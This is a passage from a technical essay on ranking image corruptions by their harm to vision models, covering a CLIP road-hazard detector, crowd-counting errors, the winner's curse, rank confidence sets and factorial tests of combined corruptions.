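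Shot noise's lead may come partly from how Hendrycks and Dietterich count flips. They compare each noisy frame with the clean image, because successive noisy frames do not develop from one another. In a zoom blur sequence, they instead compare each frame with the one before, which is already slightly blurred. A fair ranking by flips would compare every corrupted image with its clean original.

### A hazard detector under seven corruptions

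In the hazard detection study, Richards compared each corrupted road image with its original. The images came from BDD100K, a public collection of driving scenes, and the detector used CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions. CLIP converts an image or a sentence into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises its content. The embeddings of a picture and a fitting caption point in similar directions.

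The detector compares each image with six descriptions of hazards, such as "a cyclist in the lane", and five of safe scenes, such as "a clear lane ahead". Its hazard score is the similarity to the closest hazard description minus the similarity to the closest safe one:

Λ(x) = maxₕ ⟨f(x), g(h)⟩ − maxₙ ⟨f(x), g(n)⟩

Here f(x) is the embedding of the image, g(h) and g(n) are the embeddings of the descriptions, and the angle brackets stand for similarity. A positive score means "hazardous" and a negative one "not hazardous".

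For each of seven corruptions at five severities, Richards measured how far the corruption moved the image's embedding (embedding drift), how much it changed the hazard score (margin drift), and whether the verdict flipped:

embedding drift = ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖

margin drift = |Λ(x) − Λ(x′)|

Embedding drift is attractive to evaluators because it needs neither labels nor a definition of the task. Richards used the Spearman correlation to test whether it predicts changes in the decision. This correlation is 1 when two measures rank the images in the same order and near 0 when the orders are unrelated.

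| Corruption | Correlation of embedding drift with margin drift | All flips (%) | To "hazardous" (%) | To "not hazardous" (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motion blur | 0.46 | 24.2 | 4.2 | 20.1 |
| Occlusion | 0.27 | 17.8 | 15.3 | 2.5 |
| Gaussian blur | 0.59 | 16.2 | 2.7 | 13.5 |
| Low light | 0.55 | 15.4 | 3.4 | 12.0 |
| Fog | 0.35 | 10.8 | 5.8 | 5.1 |
| JPEG compression | 0.71 | 10.8 | 0.7 | 10.2 |
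| Downsampling | 0.62 | 5.9 | 1.8 | 4.1 |

The correlation was fairly strong for JPEG compression and weak for occlusion and fog. JPEG compression moved the embeddings a good deal but flipped relatively few verdicts. Motion blur and occlusion flipped the most verdicts, and they changed the hazard score more than their embedding drift would suggest. Ranking the corruptions by embedding drift would therefore mislead readers about which ones are most likely to change a verdict.

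The geometry of the score helps to explain this. As long as the closest hazard description h* and the closest safe description n* stay the same, the score is ⟨f(x), g(h*) − g(n*)⟩. Only movement along the direction g(h*) − g(n*) changes it, and an embedding can move a long way in other directions without affecting the verdict. Richards derives an upper limit from this:

margin drift ≤ L × embedding drift, where L = ‖g(h*) − g(n*)‖

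L was between 0.70 and 1.10, depending on the descriptions, but in the data the margin drift never seemed to exceed about 0.05 to 0.07 times the embedding drift. The limit is therefore more than ten times too loose to be a useful prediction. The condition behind the limit also often fails. Under motion blur, the closest hazard description stayed the same for only 30.6 per cent of images.

Even margin drift does not fully determine flips, because a small change in the score can reverse a borderline verdict and a large one may leave a clear verdict unchanged. For an evaluator who cares about the decision, flips are the best of the three measures.

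### Misses against false alarms

Richards labels the rate of flips to "not hazardous" FNR and the rate of flips to "hazardous" FPR. These abbreviations normally stand for the share of real hazards missed and the share of safe scenes flagged as hazardous. In this study the two rates add up to the total flip rate, apart from rounding, so they are shares of all verdicts.

Since motion blur leads on misses and occlusion on false alarms, an evaluator who cares about both has to combine them. She can do so by giving each kind of error a cost. Let a miss cost 1 and a false alarm k. The expected cost per 100 images is then

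motion blur: 20.1 + 4.2k

occlusion: 2.5 + 15.3k

Motion blur and occlusion do equal damage when 17.6 = 11.1k, so k is about 1.6. Occlusion ranks above motion blur only if a false alarm is more than 1.6 times as bad as a miss. Most people would say failing to see a pedestrian is worse than braking unnecessarily, which makes k less than 1 and leaves motion blur ranked first.

The rest of the ranking is more sensitive to k. Occlusion ranks last when a false alarm counts less than about an eighth as much as a miss, and second once it counts nine tenths as much. An evaluator who only needs to know which corruption ranks first doesn't need an exact value of k, only whether it is above or below 1.6.

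This break-even point belongs to the mix of scenes in the test. Richards does not report how many of the clean images the detector called hazardous, but suppose it was half. Motion blur then hides 40.2 per cent of the hazards and causes false alarms on 8.4 per cent of the safe scenes. The figures for occlusion are 5.0 and 30.6 per cent. Now suppose the car drives on a quiet motorway where only one image in 20 shows a hazard, and the detector fails at the same rates:

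| Condition | Misses per 100 images | False alarms per 100 images |
|---|---|---|
| Motion blur | 2.0 | 8.0 |
| Occlusion | 0.25 | 29.1 |

The break-even value of k falls to about 0.08, so motion blur now ranks first only if a miss is at least 12 times as bad as a false alarm. If the railway's model behaved the same way and one image in 10,000 showed an obstruction, a miss would have to be about 6,300 times as bad.

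A developer may therefore be right to call motion blur dominant on a balanced set of test images, while occlusion does more harm on a line where the track is almost always clear. The railway should compute the miss rate among images with an obstruction and the false alarm rate among images without one, then weight each rate by the share of such images at its own crossings. The result measures the harm only while a condition is present, so the railway still has to account separately for how often each condition occurs.

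Richards's percentages can't be used as real error rates in such a calculation, because they measure changes from the clean verdicts, not disagreement with true labels. If the detector wrongly calls an empty road hazardous and blur reverses the verdict, the study records a flip to "not hazardous", although the new verdict is correct. The main evidence that the clean verdicts are sensible is that the highest-scoring images show busy scenes and the lowest-scoring ones mostly show clear roads. This is little evidence about the borderline scenes, where flips are most likely.

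Richards also set the severity ranges by hand. Occlusion covered 5 to 60 per cent of the image, and the motion blur filter was 3 to 25 pixels wide. Motion blur's first-place ranking depends partly on where these ranges end.

Downsampling may have ranked last for a similar reason. Its five levels reduced the images to between 90 and 20 per cent of their original size. BDD100K images are 720 pixels high, and the common versions of CLIP shrink them to 224, or 31 per cent. If Richards used one of these, four of the five levels removed mostly detail that CLIP would have discarded anyway.

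### When the output is a number

When a vision system estimates a quantity, such as the number of people in a crowd, the evaluator must also decide how much weight to give large errors. Hasan and Peng (2026), in *CrowdCC*, tested 26 crowd-counting models on four sets of images, with 23 corruptions at three severities. They ranked the corruptions by two common measures. The mean absolute error (MAE) is how many people the count is off by, on average. The root mean square error (RMSE) is the square root of the average squared error, which gives large errors more weight.

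MAE and RMSE can rank corruptions differently. Suppose motion blur makes each of ten counts wrong by 10 people, and a change of viewpoint makes nine counts wrong by 4 people and one by 55. Motion blur has the higher MAE (10 against 9.1), but the change of viewpoint has the higher RMSE (17.8 against 10). RMSE is the more sensible measure if a single bad miscount could lead to a crush at a stadium gate.

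In the real results, camera motion blur fell from seventh to twelfth when Hasan and Peng replaced MAE with RMSE, and viewpoint shift rose four places. They suggest that the two corruptions concentrate their errors differently across scenes. But the same five corruptions remained at the top, so an evaluator looking only for the worst few could have used either measure. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.94. Hasan and Peng conclude that the ranking is robust to the choice of measure, which is fair for the two they compared.

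Another of their choices had a larger effect. They expressed each increase in error as a percentage of the clean error, then averaged the percentages over the four image sets:

relative degradation = 100 × (corrupted error − clean error) / clean error

By this measure, far-field defocus, which blurs the distant part of the scene, came first with an average increase of 98.75 per cent. But it led in only one of the four sets:

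| Image set | Most damaging corruption | Increase in MAE | Increase under far-field defocus |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShanghaiTech A | Snow | 54% | 22% |
| ShanghaiTech B | Far-field defocus | 320% | 320% |
| UCF-QNRF | Highlight clipping | 49% | 29% |
| JHU-Crowd++ | Gaussian noise | 58% | 24% |

ShanghaiTech B has smaller crowds, and the median model miscounts its clean images by about 8 people, compared with 63 on ShanghaiTech A. The same increase in error is therefore a much larger percentage increase on ShanghaiTech B. Without ShanghaiTech B, far-field defocus would average 25 per cent and fall to about eighth place, and Gaussian noise would rank first with 47 per cent.

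Within one image set, ranking the corruptions by percentage or by number of people gives the same order, because every corruption has the same divisor. The order can change when the evaluator averages over sets with different divisors, as it does in the published errors for CSRNet, the study's baseline network. Haze ranks first by average percentage, at about 121%, and highlight clipping ranks second, at about 115%. By the average number of extra people miscounted, highlight clipping ranks first, with 51, and haze ranks fifth, with 31.

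Crowd size matters in the same way. Hasan and Peng found that corruption added an average of 32.1 people to the error in the densest quarter of scenes and 4.9 in the sparsest. As a share of the crowd, the added error was twice as large in the sparse scenes. A station manager enforcing an occupancy limit should probably use the absolute error, and should test on crowds of the size she expects.

The ranking also depends on whether the correct count includes people hidden by a corruption. For the seven of the 23 corruptions that hide some people, Hasan and Peng adjusted the labels to count only those still visible, and scaled the error up to allow for the smaller crowd. Foreground occlusion, such as a pole or banner in front of the camera, ranked 20th by this measure. This is a fair test of the model, since it cannot be expected to count people who are not visible in the image.

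The system's operator may still need to know about the hidden people. Foreground occlusion typically hid about 16 per cent of the people in an image. In an average ShanghaiTech A crowd of 433, that is about 70 people, more than the median model's error on the clean images. If the labels had included everyone present, occlusion would have ranked much higher. The same choice arises when mud on the crossing camera's window completely hides a van. A developer can reasonably leave that image out when judging the model, but the safety manager should count it as a miss, because the train driver gets no warning.

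## Checking that first place is not an accident of the test

A corruption sweep measures one accuracy drop per corruption on a single sample of images. If the railway had filmed the crossing on other days, every drop would have been slightly different, and another corruption might have come first. The corruption with the largest measured drop may therefore not be the most harmful one, and even if it is, chance may have exaggerated its drop.

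### Why the largest drop is probably too large

Each observed drop is the true drop, which the model would show over an unlimited supply of similar images, plus a sampling error that depends on which images happened to be in the test. Sorting by observed drop favours corruptions whose sampling error made them look worse. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. Zrnic and Fithian (2024), in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse*, describe it for any set of noisy estimates X₁, …, Xₘ with true values θ₁, …, θₘ. The winner is the candidate with the largest estimate,

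î = arg maxᵢ Xᵢ

and its estimate tends to lie above its true value, especially when many candidates are close together.

Suppose the railway's four corruptions all have a true drop of 10 points, measured with a standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) of 0.9 points. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, each corruption comes first one time in four, and the largest observed drop averages 10.9 points. This upward bias grows with the number of candidates. If the candidates are equal, it averages 1.0 standard errors with four of them, 1.7 with the 15 corruptions of ImageNet-C and 2.6 with the 133 settings of VLM-RobustBench. If one corruption is far worse than the rest, there is almost no bias, because it would come first whatever its sampling error.

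### The standard error of a drop

The model sees the same images clean and corrupted, so only the images on which its correctness changes contribute to the drop. Of n images, let b be the number that go from right to wrong and c the number that go from wrong to right. Then

accuracy drop = (b − c) / n

standard error = (1/n) × √(b + c − (b − c)²/n)

In the earlier example of 100 images, with 12 going from right to wrong and 4 from wrong to right, the drop of 8 points has a standard error of 3.9 points. Treating the clean and corrupted results as unrelated samples would give 4.9, which is too large. With 2,000 images and the same rates, the correct standard error would fall to 0.9.

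To compare two corruptions, the evaluator uses the same formula, but b is now the number of images the model gets right under the first corruption and wrong under the second, and c is the reverse. The clean results cancel out. She needs this standard error to judge which corruption came first. Checking whether the error bars of the two drops overlap is a poor substitute, because the model may fail on mostly the same images under both corruptions, which would make the gap between the drops much more certain than either drop.

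The formula assumes that the images are independent. If the railway's 2,000 images are frames from 40 video clips, neighbouring frames show the same van in the same light, and the test contains much less information than 2,000 independent images would. The evaluator should then calculate the drop for each clip and work out the standard error from how much the drops vary between clips.

### A 5.6-point drop on 532 questions

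VLM-RobustBench, which tests vision-language models on 133 corruption settings, shows how much these calculations matter. On the 532 questions from MMMU-Pro, both Molmo2 models had their largest drop, 5.6 points, under high-level upsampling. Could a drop that large appear by chance if none of the 133 settings did any harm?

Whether chance could explain first place depends on how many answers switch between right and wrong. Suppose 15 per cent do, and each switch is equally likely to go either way. The standard error is then √(0.15/532), or about 1.7 points, and the largest of 133 independent differences averages 2.6 times that, or about 4.4 points. At least one drop of 5.6 points or more would appear by chance in about 6 per cent of such tests, so a drop that large is weak evidence of real harm.

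The assumed 15 per cent is too high. Saxena and colleagues counted the changes in both directions, and for both Molmo2 models these add up to just under 5 per cent of answers, averaged over all settings. At that rate, the standard error falls to about 1.0 point and the average largest difference to about 2.5, so chance is a poor explanation for a drop of 5.6. The 2.5 should be somewhat higher because changes are more common at the high level, but correlation between the settings lowers it. The settings are correlated because all 133 drops share one clean run and similar corruptions tend to cause errors on the same questions. If every pair of settings had a correlation of 0.5, the figure would be about 1.8.

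The test may not have had 532 questions, because five of the nine clean scores published for the main models cannot come from that total. For example, Gemma's score is 33.0 per cent, but 175 correct answers out of 532 would give 32.9 and 176 would give 33.1. All nine scores are possible with 324 questions. That total would give a standard error of about 1.2 points and an average largest difference of 3.2, still well below 5.6.

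Upsampling therefore seems to harm the Molmo2 models, but the test does not establish that it harms them most. For the larger model, Molmo2-8B, elastic distortion caused a drop of 4.9 points, only 0.7 less than upsampling, and zoom blur caused a drop of 4.6. If we also assume that the model's correctness differed between upsampling and elastic distortion on 5 per cent of questions, the standard error of the gap between them would be about 1.0 point, which is larger than the gap itself.

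In four of the nine models, two corruptions tied exactly for the largest drop on MMMU-Pro. The summary of worst cases lists only one of each pair, always the one that comes first alphabetically. "Elastic distortion" may therefore be the published worst case for the three Qwen models only because of how a program sorted the names.

The result for Molmo2-8B is clearer on MMBench. Upsampling lowered its score by 33.9 points and elastic distortion by 25.6. This 8.3-point gap would be more than four standard errors even if the two corruptions gave different results on 30 per cent of the 869 questions.

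### What fixed seeds leave to chance

A starting value called the seed determines the random numbers that software uses to generate noise. Saxena and colleagues fixed the seed for every image. They argue that when a stronger level did less damage than a weaker one, the result reflected the model's true behaviour rather than sampling variance.

Fixing the seeds makes the result repeatable but does not show whether it would hold on other questions. Anyone who reruns the test with the same seeds gets the same images, and most of the models choose their answers without randomness, so the scores should repeat. But a separate seed selected the questions, one fifth of each benchmark. A different value would have selected different questions, and different augmentation seeds would have put the noise in different places.

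If a corruption did no harm at any of its three levels, the three scores would fall in a random order. Damage rises at each step in only one of the six possible orders, so the levels would appear out of order five times in six, ignoring ties. On MMMU-Pro, 56 per cent of the sequences were out of order, and chance could account for much of this because many settings did little measurable harm.

Qwen3-VL-4B scored higher on corrupted images than on clean ones in 74 per cent of the MMMU-Pro settings. Saxena and colleagues take this to confirm that the model relies little on the images in this test. However, the average gain was only about half a point, or two or three questions in 532. If the clean run happened to go wrong on a few borderline questions, all 133 settings would look better by comparison, but the order of the corruptions would not change.

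For corruptions with a random element, the evaluator should repeat the sweep with several seeds, which requires no new images. If first place changes from one seed to the next, the order is unstable.

### Resampling the whole ranking

The bootstrap is a method for estimating how much a result would vary between samples, using only the sample at hand. To apply it to a ranking, the evaluator arranges the saved outputs in a table with one row per image, and one column for the clean result and for each corruption setting. Then she proceeds as follows:

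1. Draw rows at random, with replacement, until the new table is as long as the old one. Some images will appear several times and others not at all.
2. Recalculate every corruption's damage from the new table and rank the corruptions again.
3. Repeat this several thousand times.
4. Count how often each corruption comes first.

This requires no further runs of the model. Drawing whole rows keeps the results for each image together, which preserves the correlation between corruptions. If the images come from video clips, she should draw whole clips. She should also repeat every choice that the data influenced. For example, if she dropped the severity at which the model failed completely, she should apply that rule again to each new table.

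The share of first places is not the probability that a corruption is truly the worst. If two corruptions have equal true drops, one will still lead by at least one standard error of the gap about a third of the time, by chance. The bootstrap resamples around the observed lead, so when that lead is one standard error, the same corruption comes first in about 84 per cent of the new tables. A share of 84 per cent is therefore weak evidence, but a share close to a half shows clearly that the test hasn't separated the leaders.

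### Confidence sets for ranks

An evaluator who wants a formal guarantee can calculate a confidence set for each rank. Chetverikov, Mogstad and colleagues (2024), in *csranks*, describe software for this and use it on an international ranking of school systems. The method works from differences between pairs. To find the possible ranks of motion blur, say, the evaluator takes the gap between its drop and that of every other corruption, and puts an interval around each gap:

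gap ± c × standard error of the gap

The multiplier c must be large enough for all the intervals to hold at once with 95 per cent confidence. She finds it by simulation, repeatedly drawing random errors with the same correlations as the real estimates and recording the largest gap each time, measured in standard errors. She sets c to the value that 95 per cent of these largest gaps stay below.

Next she counts the corruptions that are clearly worse than motion blur and those that are clearly milder, meaning that the whole interval for the difference lies on one side of zero. If one of the 15 corruptions is clearly worse and ten are clearly milder, motion blur ranks between second and fifth. If she needs sets of possible ranks for all 15 corruptions together, c must be large enough to cover every pair. For independent estimates with equal standard errors, that makes c about 3.4, compared with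 1.96 for a single comparison.

The candidates for first place are all the corruptions whose set, among these joint sets, includes rank 1. *Simultaneous Confidence Intervals for Ranks With Application to Ranking Institutions* (2018) uses Tukey's test, a standard way of comparing all pairs, to construct the same kind of set. The method in *csranks* allows for correlated estimates, which suits a corruption sweep because every corruption is tested on the same images.

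A large test can still leave a single candidate for the dominant shift. On ImageNet-C, if impulse noise and glass blur gave different results on a fifth of the 50,000 photographs, the standard error of the gap between their error rates would be 0.2 points at any one severity. ResNet-50's gap is about 3 points, so sampling error is unlikely to explain why impulse noise ranks first.

### Estimating the winner's drop

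Identifying the worst corruption and stating how bad it is are separate aims. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a study of experiments that compare several treatments, finds that they call for different estimates. In its comparisons, choosing the treatment with the best observed result kept the loss from wrong choices lowest, whatever the size of the true effects. The uncorrected result is also a good estimate of the winner's effect when the true effects are far apart, but it needs correcting when several candidates are close. A developer deciding which weakness to work on can usually follow the observed ranking, but an assessor who will write "motion blur lowers the score by 10 points" in a safety case should correct the estimate.

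The most transparent way to correct for the winner's curse is to pick the leading corruption on one set of images and estimate the drop it causes on another. The second set played no part in the choice, so the winner's curse does not affect the new estimate. The two sets should come from different clips, and preferably from different days. To confirm that the leading corruption causes a larger drop than the runner-up, the evaluator has to test both on the second set.

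Splitting one set of images in two leaves fewer images for choosing the leader, so the wrong corruption comes first more often. If the railway uses 1,000 of its 2,000 images for that choice, the standard error rises from 0.9 to 1.2 points. Bakshi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity*, try to reduce this problem by adding a controlled amount of randomness to the choice and allowing for it in the estimate. They report that their method selects almost as well as taking the top candidates and gives shorter confidence intervals than existing approaches.

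If no more images are available, the evaluator can widen the interval around the winner's drop. The simplest way is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted 5 per cent chance of error equally among the candidates. With a standard error of 0.9, the margin grows from 1.8 to 2.2 points for four corruptions, and would grow to 3.2 for 133 settings. The correction is valid however the errors are correlated, but it makes the interval wider than necessary when most candidates are too far behind the leader to have had much chance of winning.

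Zrnic and Fithian's zoom correction avoids much of this waste. For each possible set of true drops, it gives every corruption a margin of r or half its distance from the top, whichever is larger. Corruptions far from the top then have such wide margins that they use almost none of the 5 per cent, which leaves more for those near the top and allows r to be smaller. The winner's interval contains every value of its drop that is compatible with the data under this rule. The interval is nearly the ordinary one when the winner is far ahead, but r is as large as in a full correction for every candidate when all the true drops are equal.

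The earlier hybrid method of Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey first builds intervals for all the candidates, then adjusts for which one won. Zrnic and Fithian point out that it relies on normally distributed errors and can't fully return to the ordinary interval when there is a clear winner. Normality is a reasonable approximation for a corruption sweep with thousands of images, so the second limitation is probably more important.

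### Spending a limited test budget

Most sweeps give every corruption the same number of images, so much of the effort goes to corruptions that are obviously mild. This matters mainly when the model is slow or when a technician has to spray the camera window with muddy water.

Finding the most damaging corruption with a limited number of tests is a case of what statisticians call best-arm identification. The name comes from a gambler with a limited number of coins who wants to find the slot machine, or one-armed bandit, that pays best. Here each corruption is an arm, testing it on one image is a pull, and the "best" arm is the one that does the most damage. In a simple strategy called *successive halving*, the evaluator tests all the candidates on a few images, drops the milder half, and tests the rest on twice as many images, repeating until two remain.

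| Round | Corruptions | New images for each | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 100 | 1,600 |
| 2 | 8 | 200 | 1,600 |
| 3 | 4 | 400 | 1,600 |
| 4 | 2 | 800 | 1,600 |

By the end, the last two corruptions have each been tested on 1,500 images. An equal split of the same 6,400 runs among all the corruptions would have given them 400 each, and the standard error of the gap between them would be almost twice as large. In every round, all the remaining corruptions should be applied to the same images so that the comparison stays paired.

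The main risk is removing the worst corruption early by chance. After 100 images, the standard error of a measured drop may be around 4 points, as in the example above. A more cautious evaluator removes a corruption only when its interval shows it is clearly milder than the leader, though the test may then take longer. She also learns little about the order of the corruptions she removes, so this approach does not suit a developer who wants the full ranking.

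Saxena and colleagues used a fifth of each benchmark to keep the number of runs manageable. For MMMU-Pro, that means about 71,000 runs per model, including the clean ones. With slightly fewer runs, they could have tested all 133 settings on 266 questions and then the twelve most damaging on all 2,658. If 5 per cent of answers switched between right and wrong, the standard error for those twelve would be about 0.4 points instead of 1.0.

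Stopping early does not remove the winner's curse, because the finalists are still the corruptions that looked worst in the earlier rounds. *MUSE* (2025) covers how to plan an experiment with several treatments both to choose a winner and to estimate its effect. For a corruption sweep, the easiest way to do this is to set aside some images before the first round and use them only for the final estimate.

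### When each corruption meets different images

If each corruption was applied to different material, the test can't separate the effect of the corruption from the effect of the material. Adding more images reduces sampling error but doesn't remove this confound.

GRAPE-Bench, the video test by He and colleagues in which glass occlusion caused the largest drop, contains 10,841 groups of three questions about a video. Each group received only one of the twelve corruptions, so different corruptions were tested on different sets of videos. Each drop is a fair comparison between clean and corrupted versions of the same videos, but a difference between two corruptions' drops may partly reflect differences between their videos.

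How much this matters depends on which corruptions are compared. The eight corruptions for scenes of daily life were spread evenly over the same sources, with about 980 groups each. The models' average accuracy on the clean versions was also similar for all eight, between 80.6 and 82.1 per cent, so a few unusual videos are unlikely to explain glass occlusion's 6-point lead over defocus blur. The preset strengths might explain it, because glass occlusion could have ranked below defocus blur if the smear on the glass had been lighter.

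Comparing glass occlusion with snow is much less reliable. All the snow was added to driving videos from a single source, on which the models scored only about 71 per cent before any corruption, so they had fewer correct answers to lose. The questions also covered different subjects. He and colleagues make a similar point about difficulty, noting that accuracy dropped least on the hardest questions, perhaps because it was already low.

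Among the four driving corruptions, snow is only 0.6 points ahead of rain and 0.8 ahead of fog. Snow ranked first for 15 of the 23 models, rain for five and fog for two, and snow and rain tied for the remaining one. The 15 results are not independent, because all the models saw the same snowy videos. If those videos happened to contain harder scenes, snow would look worse for every model.

The usual remedy is a crossed design, which applies every corruption to every image, as in ImageNet-C. Crossing all twelve corruptions with all 10,841 groups would take twelve times as many corrupted videos, but He and colleagues could have kept the total about the same by choosing 900 groups at random and applying all twelve corruptions to each. This would cover fewer scenes, and some combinations, such as snow in a kitchen, would make no sense. Where the combinations do make sense, the evaluator would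 test both corruptions with the same questions about the same videos and could use the paired standard error to judge the gap.

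## Testing corruptions that occur together

At dusk, a camera can keep its pictures bright in three ways, each with a side effect. Opening the aperture wider lets in more light but leaves less of the scene in focus, keeping the shutter open longer blurs anything that moves, and raising the sensor gain amplifies the noise along with the picture. Drenkow, Paul and colleagues start from this trade-off, which photographers call the exposure triangle, in *Causality-Driven Audits of Model Robustness* (WACV computer vision conference, 2026). They point out that correcting one of the three effects may only replace it with another, and that all three can appear in the same image.

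The same trade-off applies to the level-crossing camera. In the earlier example, wind smeared each point over 8 pixels. If the light falls to a quarter, the camera can keep the shutter open four times as long, which lengthens the smear to 32 pixels. It can instead amplify the signal fourfold, but with a quarter of the light, the random arrival of photons produces twice as much noise relative to the signal. Most cameras do some of both, so images taken on a windy evening are both blurred and noisy. A corruption sweep doesn't test such images, because it adds noise only to sharp images and blur only to noise-free ones.

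### Interaction

Two corruptions interact when the damage they do together differs from the sum of the damage each does alone:

interaction(A, B) = drop(A and B) − drop(A) − drop(B)

The corruptions compound each other if the interaction is positive and overlap if it is negative. The table gives invented accuracies for the railway's model, with each corruption either absent or present at one fixed strength.

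| Other corruptions in the image | Accuracy in clear air (%) | Accuracy in fog (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94 | 88 |
| Noise | 89 | 70 |
| Motion blur | 86 | 78 |
| Noise and motion blur | 81 | 60 |

A sweep at these strengths would produce only four of the eight figures: the clean accuracy and the accuracy under each corruption alone. Motion blur would cause the largest drop, at 8 points, followed by low contrast from fog at 6 and noise at 5.

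A factorial test, which runs every combination of corruptions, shows that noise lowers the model's score by 5 points in clear air but by 18 in fog, perhaps because fog has already made the edges of objects faint and a little noise hides them. The difference between these drops, 13 points, is the interaction between noise and fog. The sweep could not have detected it, because its results would have been the same if the effects had simply added up and the model had scored 83 per cent on noisy, foggy images instead of 70. To find the average effect of a corruption, the evaluator averages the differences between the four pairs of scores that differ only in that corruption. Low contrast has the largest average effect, at 13.5 points, followed by noise at 11.5 and motion blur, which ranked first in the sweep, at 9.

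The interaction between two corruptions can't change which one is worse unless a third is present. Suppose an image has both noise and blur, each at a fixed strength. Removing the noise improves performance by the joint drop minus the drop from blur alone, and removing the blur improves it by the joint drop minus the drop from noise alone. The difference between these improvements equals the difference between the two separate drops, however large the interaction is. An evaluator who wants to know whether noise or blur is worse should therefore look for other conditions that occur with them, such as fog.

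Interactions are harder to measure than drops because each one combines four accuracies instead of two. If each accuracy comes from a separate set of images of the same size, the standard error of an interaction is about 1.4 times that of a drop, so the evaluator needs twice as many images per set for the same precision. Running every condition on the same images makes the estimate more precise, as it does for a single drop.

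### When one condition hides another

The effects of corruptions tend to overlap when one corruption is already severe. In *What Would Removing This Corruption Change?*, Sobolewski, Parashar and colleagues (2026) studied models that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. In simulation, they tested six visual changes singly, in all 15 pairs and in two groups of three, with 100 attempts for each. Changing only the lighting made one model, OpenVLA, fail in 85 per cent of attempts, and changing only the camera viewpoint made it fail in 96 per cent.

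OpenVLA's failure rate cannot exceed 100 per cent when both changes are present, so correcting only the viewpoint would reduce it by at most 15 percentage points, and correcting only the lighting by at most 4. An engineer who tried one correction at a time might conclude that neither change mattered much, although either alone is enough to ruin the robot's performance. Determining how much each change contributes to the failures requires a further rule, such as Shapley attribution, which averages each change's contribution over every order in which the changes could be added.

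Interactions also differ between models. For several pairs of changes, Sobolewski and colleagues estimate that correcting both would help OpenVLA far more than the sum of the benefits of correcting each alone. For π0.5, the other model in the simulation, the estimated joint benefit was closer to the sum. These estimates come from a statistical model of failure risk, but they are a good reason for the railway to repeat its combined tests whenever it replaces the vision model.

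Overlap also appears when the corruptions affect different inputs. *Modality Fault Lines* (2026) corrupted combinations of text, audio and images and compared the models' accuracy with an additive prediction. All 16 average results were better than predicted, but five of the differences were not statistically significant. In one of these, accuracy with both text and audio corrupted was 72.3 per cent, against a prediction of 66.5. That average covered only four test cells, and the 5.8-point gap could easily be due to chance (p = 0.28).

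Some apparent overlap comes from adding the accuracy losses. If noise and blur each cut accuracy from 90 to 40 per cent, adding their losses gives a prediction of −10 per cent for both together, so any real result will look like overlap. The evaluator can instead multiply the original accuracy by the fraction of it that remains under each corruption. The choice of method can reverse the conclusion. Suppose each corruption alone lowers accuracy from 90 to 60 per cent, and both together lower it to 36. Addition gives a prediction of 30 per cent, so the corruptions seem to overlap, but multiplication gives 40 per cent (90 × ⅔ × ⅔), so they seem to compound each other. The evaluator should say which method she used and publish the accuracy for every combination, so that readers can calculate the other prediction.

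She should also avoid strengths at which one corruption makes the task impossible, because adding a second can then hardly make performance worse. Cheng, Wu and Chang (2026), in *How Robust is OCR-Reasoning?*, tested how well models read text in images and reason about it. Pixelation did the most damage of their 18 candidate corruptions, but they left it out of the main test because it made characters unrecognisable even at moderate strength. For a combined test, keeping pixelation at a milder level would be better than dropping it.

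Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*, found a similar masking effect on a much larger scale. They trained or tested over 100,000 models, using 26 methods and 168 pairs of training and test sets. Their shifts affect attributes such as colour or hairstyle, not image quality. One of their datasets consists of simple coloured shapes, which the model must classify by shape, and it illustrates the three basic shifts:

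- spurious correlation: in training, almost every square is red, but in the test any shape can be any colour;
- low data drift: some colours are rare in training but common in the test;
- unseen data shift: some colours are missing from the training images.

Combined shifts usually lowered accuracy more than single ones. The exception was spurious correlation, which lowered accuracy more on its own than the other two shifts did together, and adding either of them to it made almost no difference. Jeon and colleagues base this comparison mainly on two datasets, the coloured shapes and a collection of celebrity photographs, because the other datasets had too few images to keep the training sets equal in size.

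The study is only indirect evidence about corruptions, because its shifts come from gaps and patterns in the training data. Each combination therefore required a newly trained model, whereas a corruption sweep tests one finished model. But corruptions could plausibly mask each other in the same way. If adding blur to a very noisy image does no further harm, the model may still handle blur badly, and that weakness would appear once someone fixes the noise.

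### The number of runs

The main objection to factorial tests is their size. With n corruptions at ℓ levels each, counting "absent" as a level, there are ℓⁿ combinations. *TESTNAV* (Arif, Hartung and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of four corruptions at six levels, which makes 6⁴ = 1,296 combinations. On the railway's 2,000 images, that would take about 2.6 million runs of the model, compared with 42,000 for the sweep. The 15 corruptions of ImageNet-C at six levels would make about 470 billion combinations.

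The evaluator can reduce the number of combinations most by testing each corruption at a single strength, but then she doesn't learn how the damage grows with severity. With one strength each, the railway's four corruptions make only 2⁴ = 16 combinations, or 32,000 runs, which is fewer than the sweep needs. Fifteen corruptions still make 32,768 combinations, but she can limit the test to the clean images, each corruption alone and each pair, which makes 121.

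A fractional factorial test runs a chosen subset of all the possible combinations. With five corruptions at one strength each, for example, the evaluator can run only the 16 combinations in which an even number are present. This is enough to estimate every average effect and the interaction of every pair, if no group of three or more interacts. If three of the corruptions do interact as a group, the result will look like an interaction between the other two.

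She can also test each of the 2,000 images with 21 combinations chosen at random. The total is again 42,000 runs, and each of the 1,296 combinations appears about 32 times. That is too few to measure any one combination well, but a statistical model fitted to all the runs can estimate the average effects and the main interactions. For a railway that can run only one sweep, this is probably a better use of the runs. Before drawing the combinations, she should remove those that hardly ever occur. Strong wind usually disperses fog, for example, so the most severe blur rarely coincides with the thickest fog.

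An evaluator who wants only the worst combinations can search for them using a method proposed by Arif and colleagues. It looks for combinations that greatly reduce a model's performance while changing its input as little as possible. It starts with a random selection, keeps the best candidates and varies them to produce new ones. In four tests, one on images and the others on text and computer code, it had to run between 35.8 and 89.3 per cent of the 1,296 combinations (at least 464) to find all the targets, so it reduced the testing only modestly. The targets contained between one and four changes, so a search limited to pairs would have missed some. The method lists dangerous combinations but does not rank the corruptions within them.

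### A causal audit

All these tests require the evaluator to corrupt clean images. Drenkow and colleagues propose an audit that can use images as the camera took them, with several corruptions already present, and separates their effects statistically.

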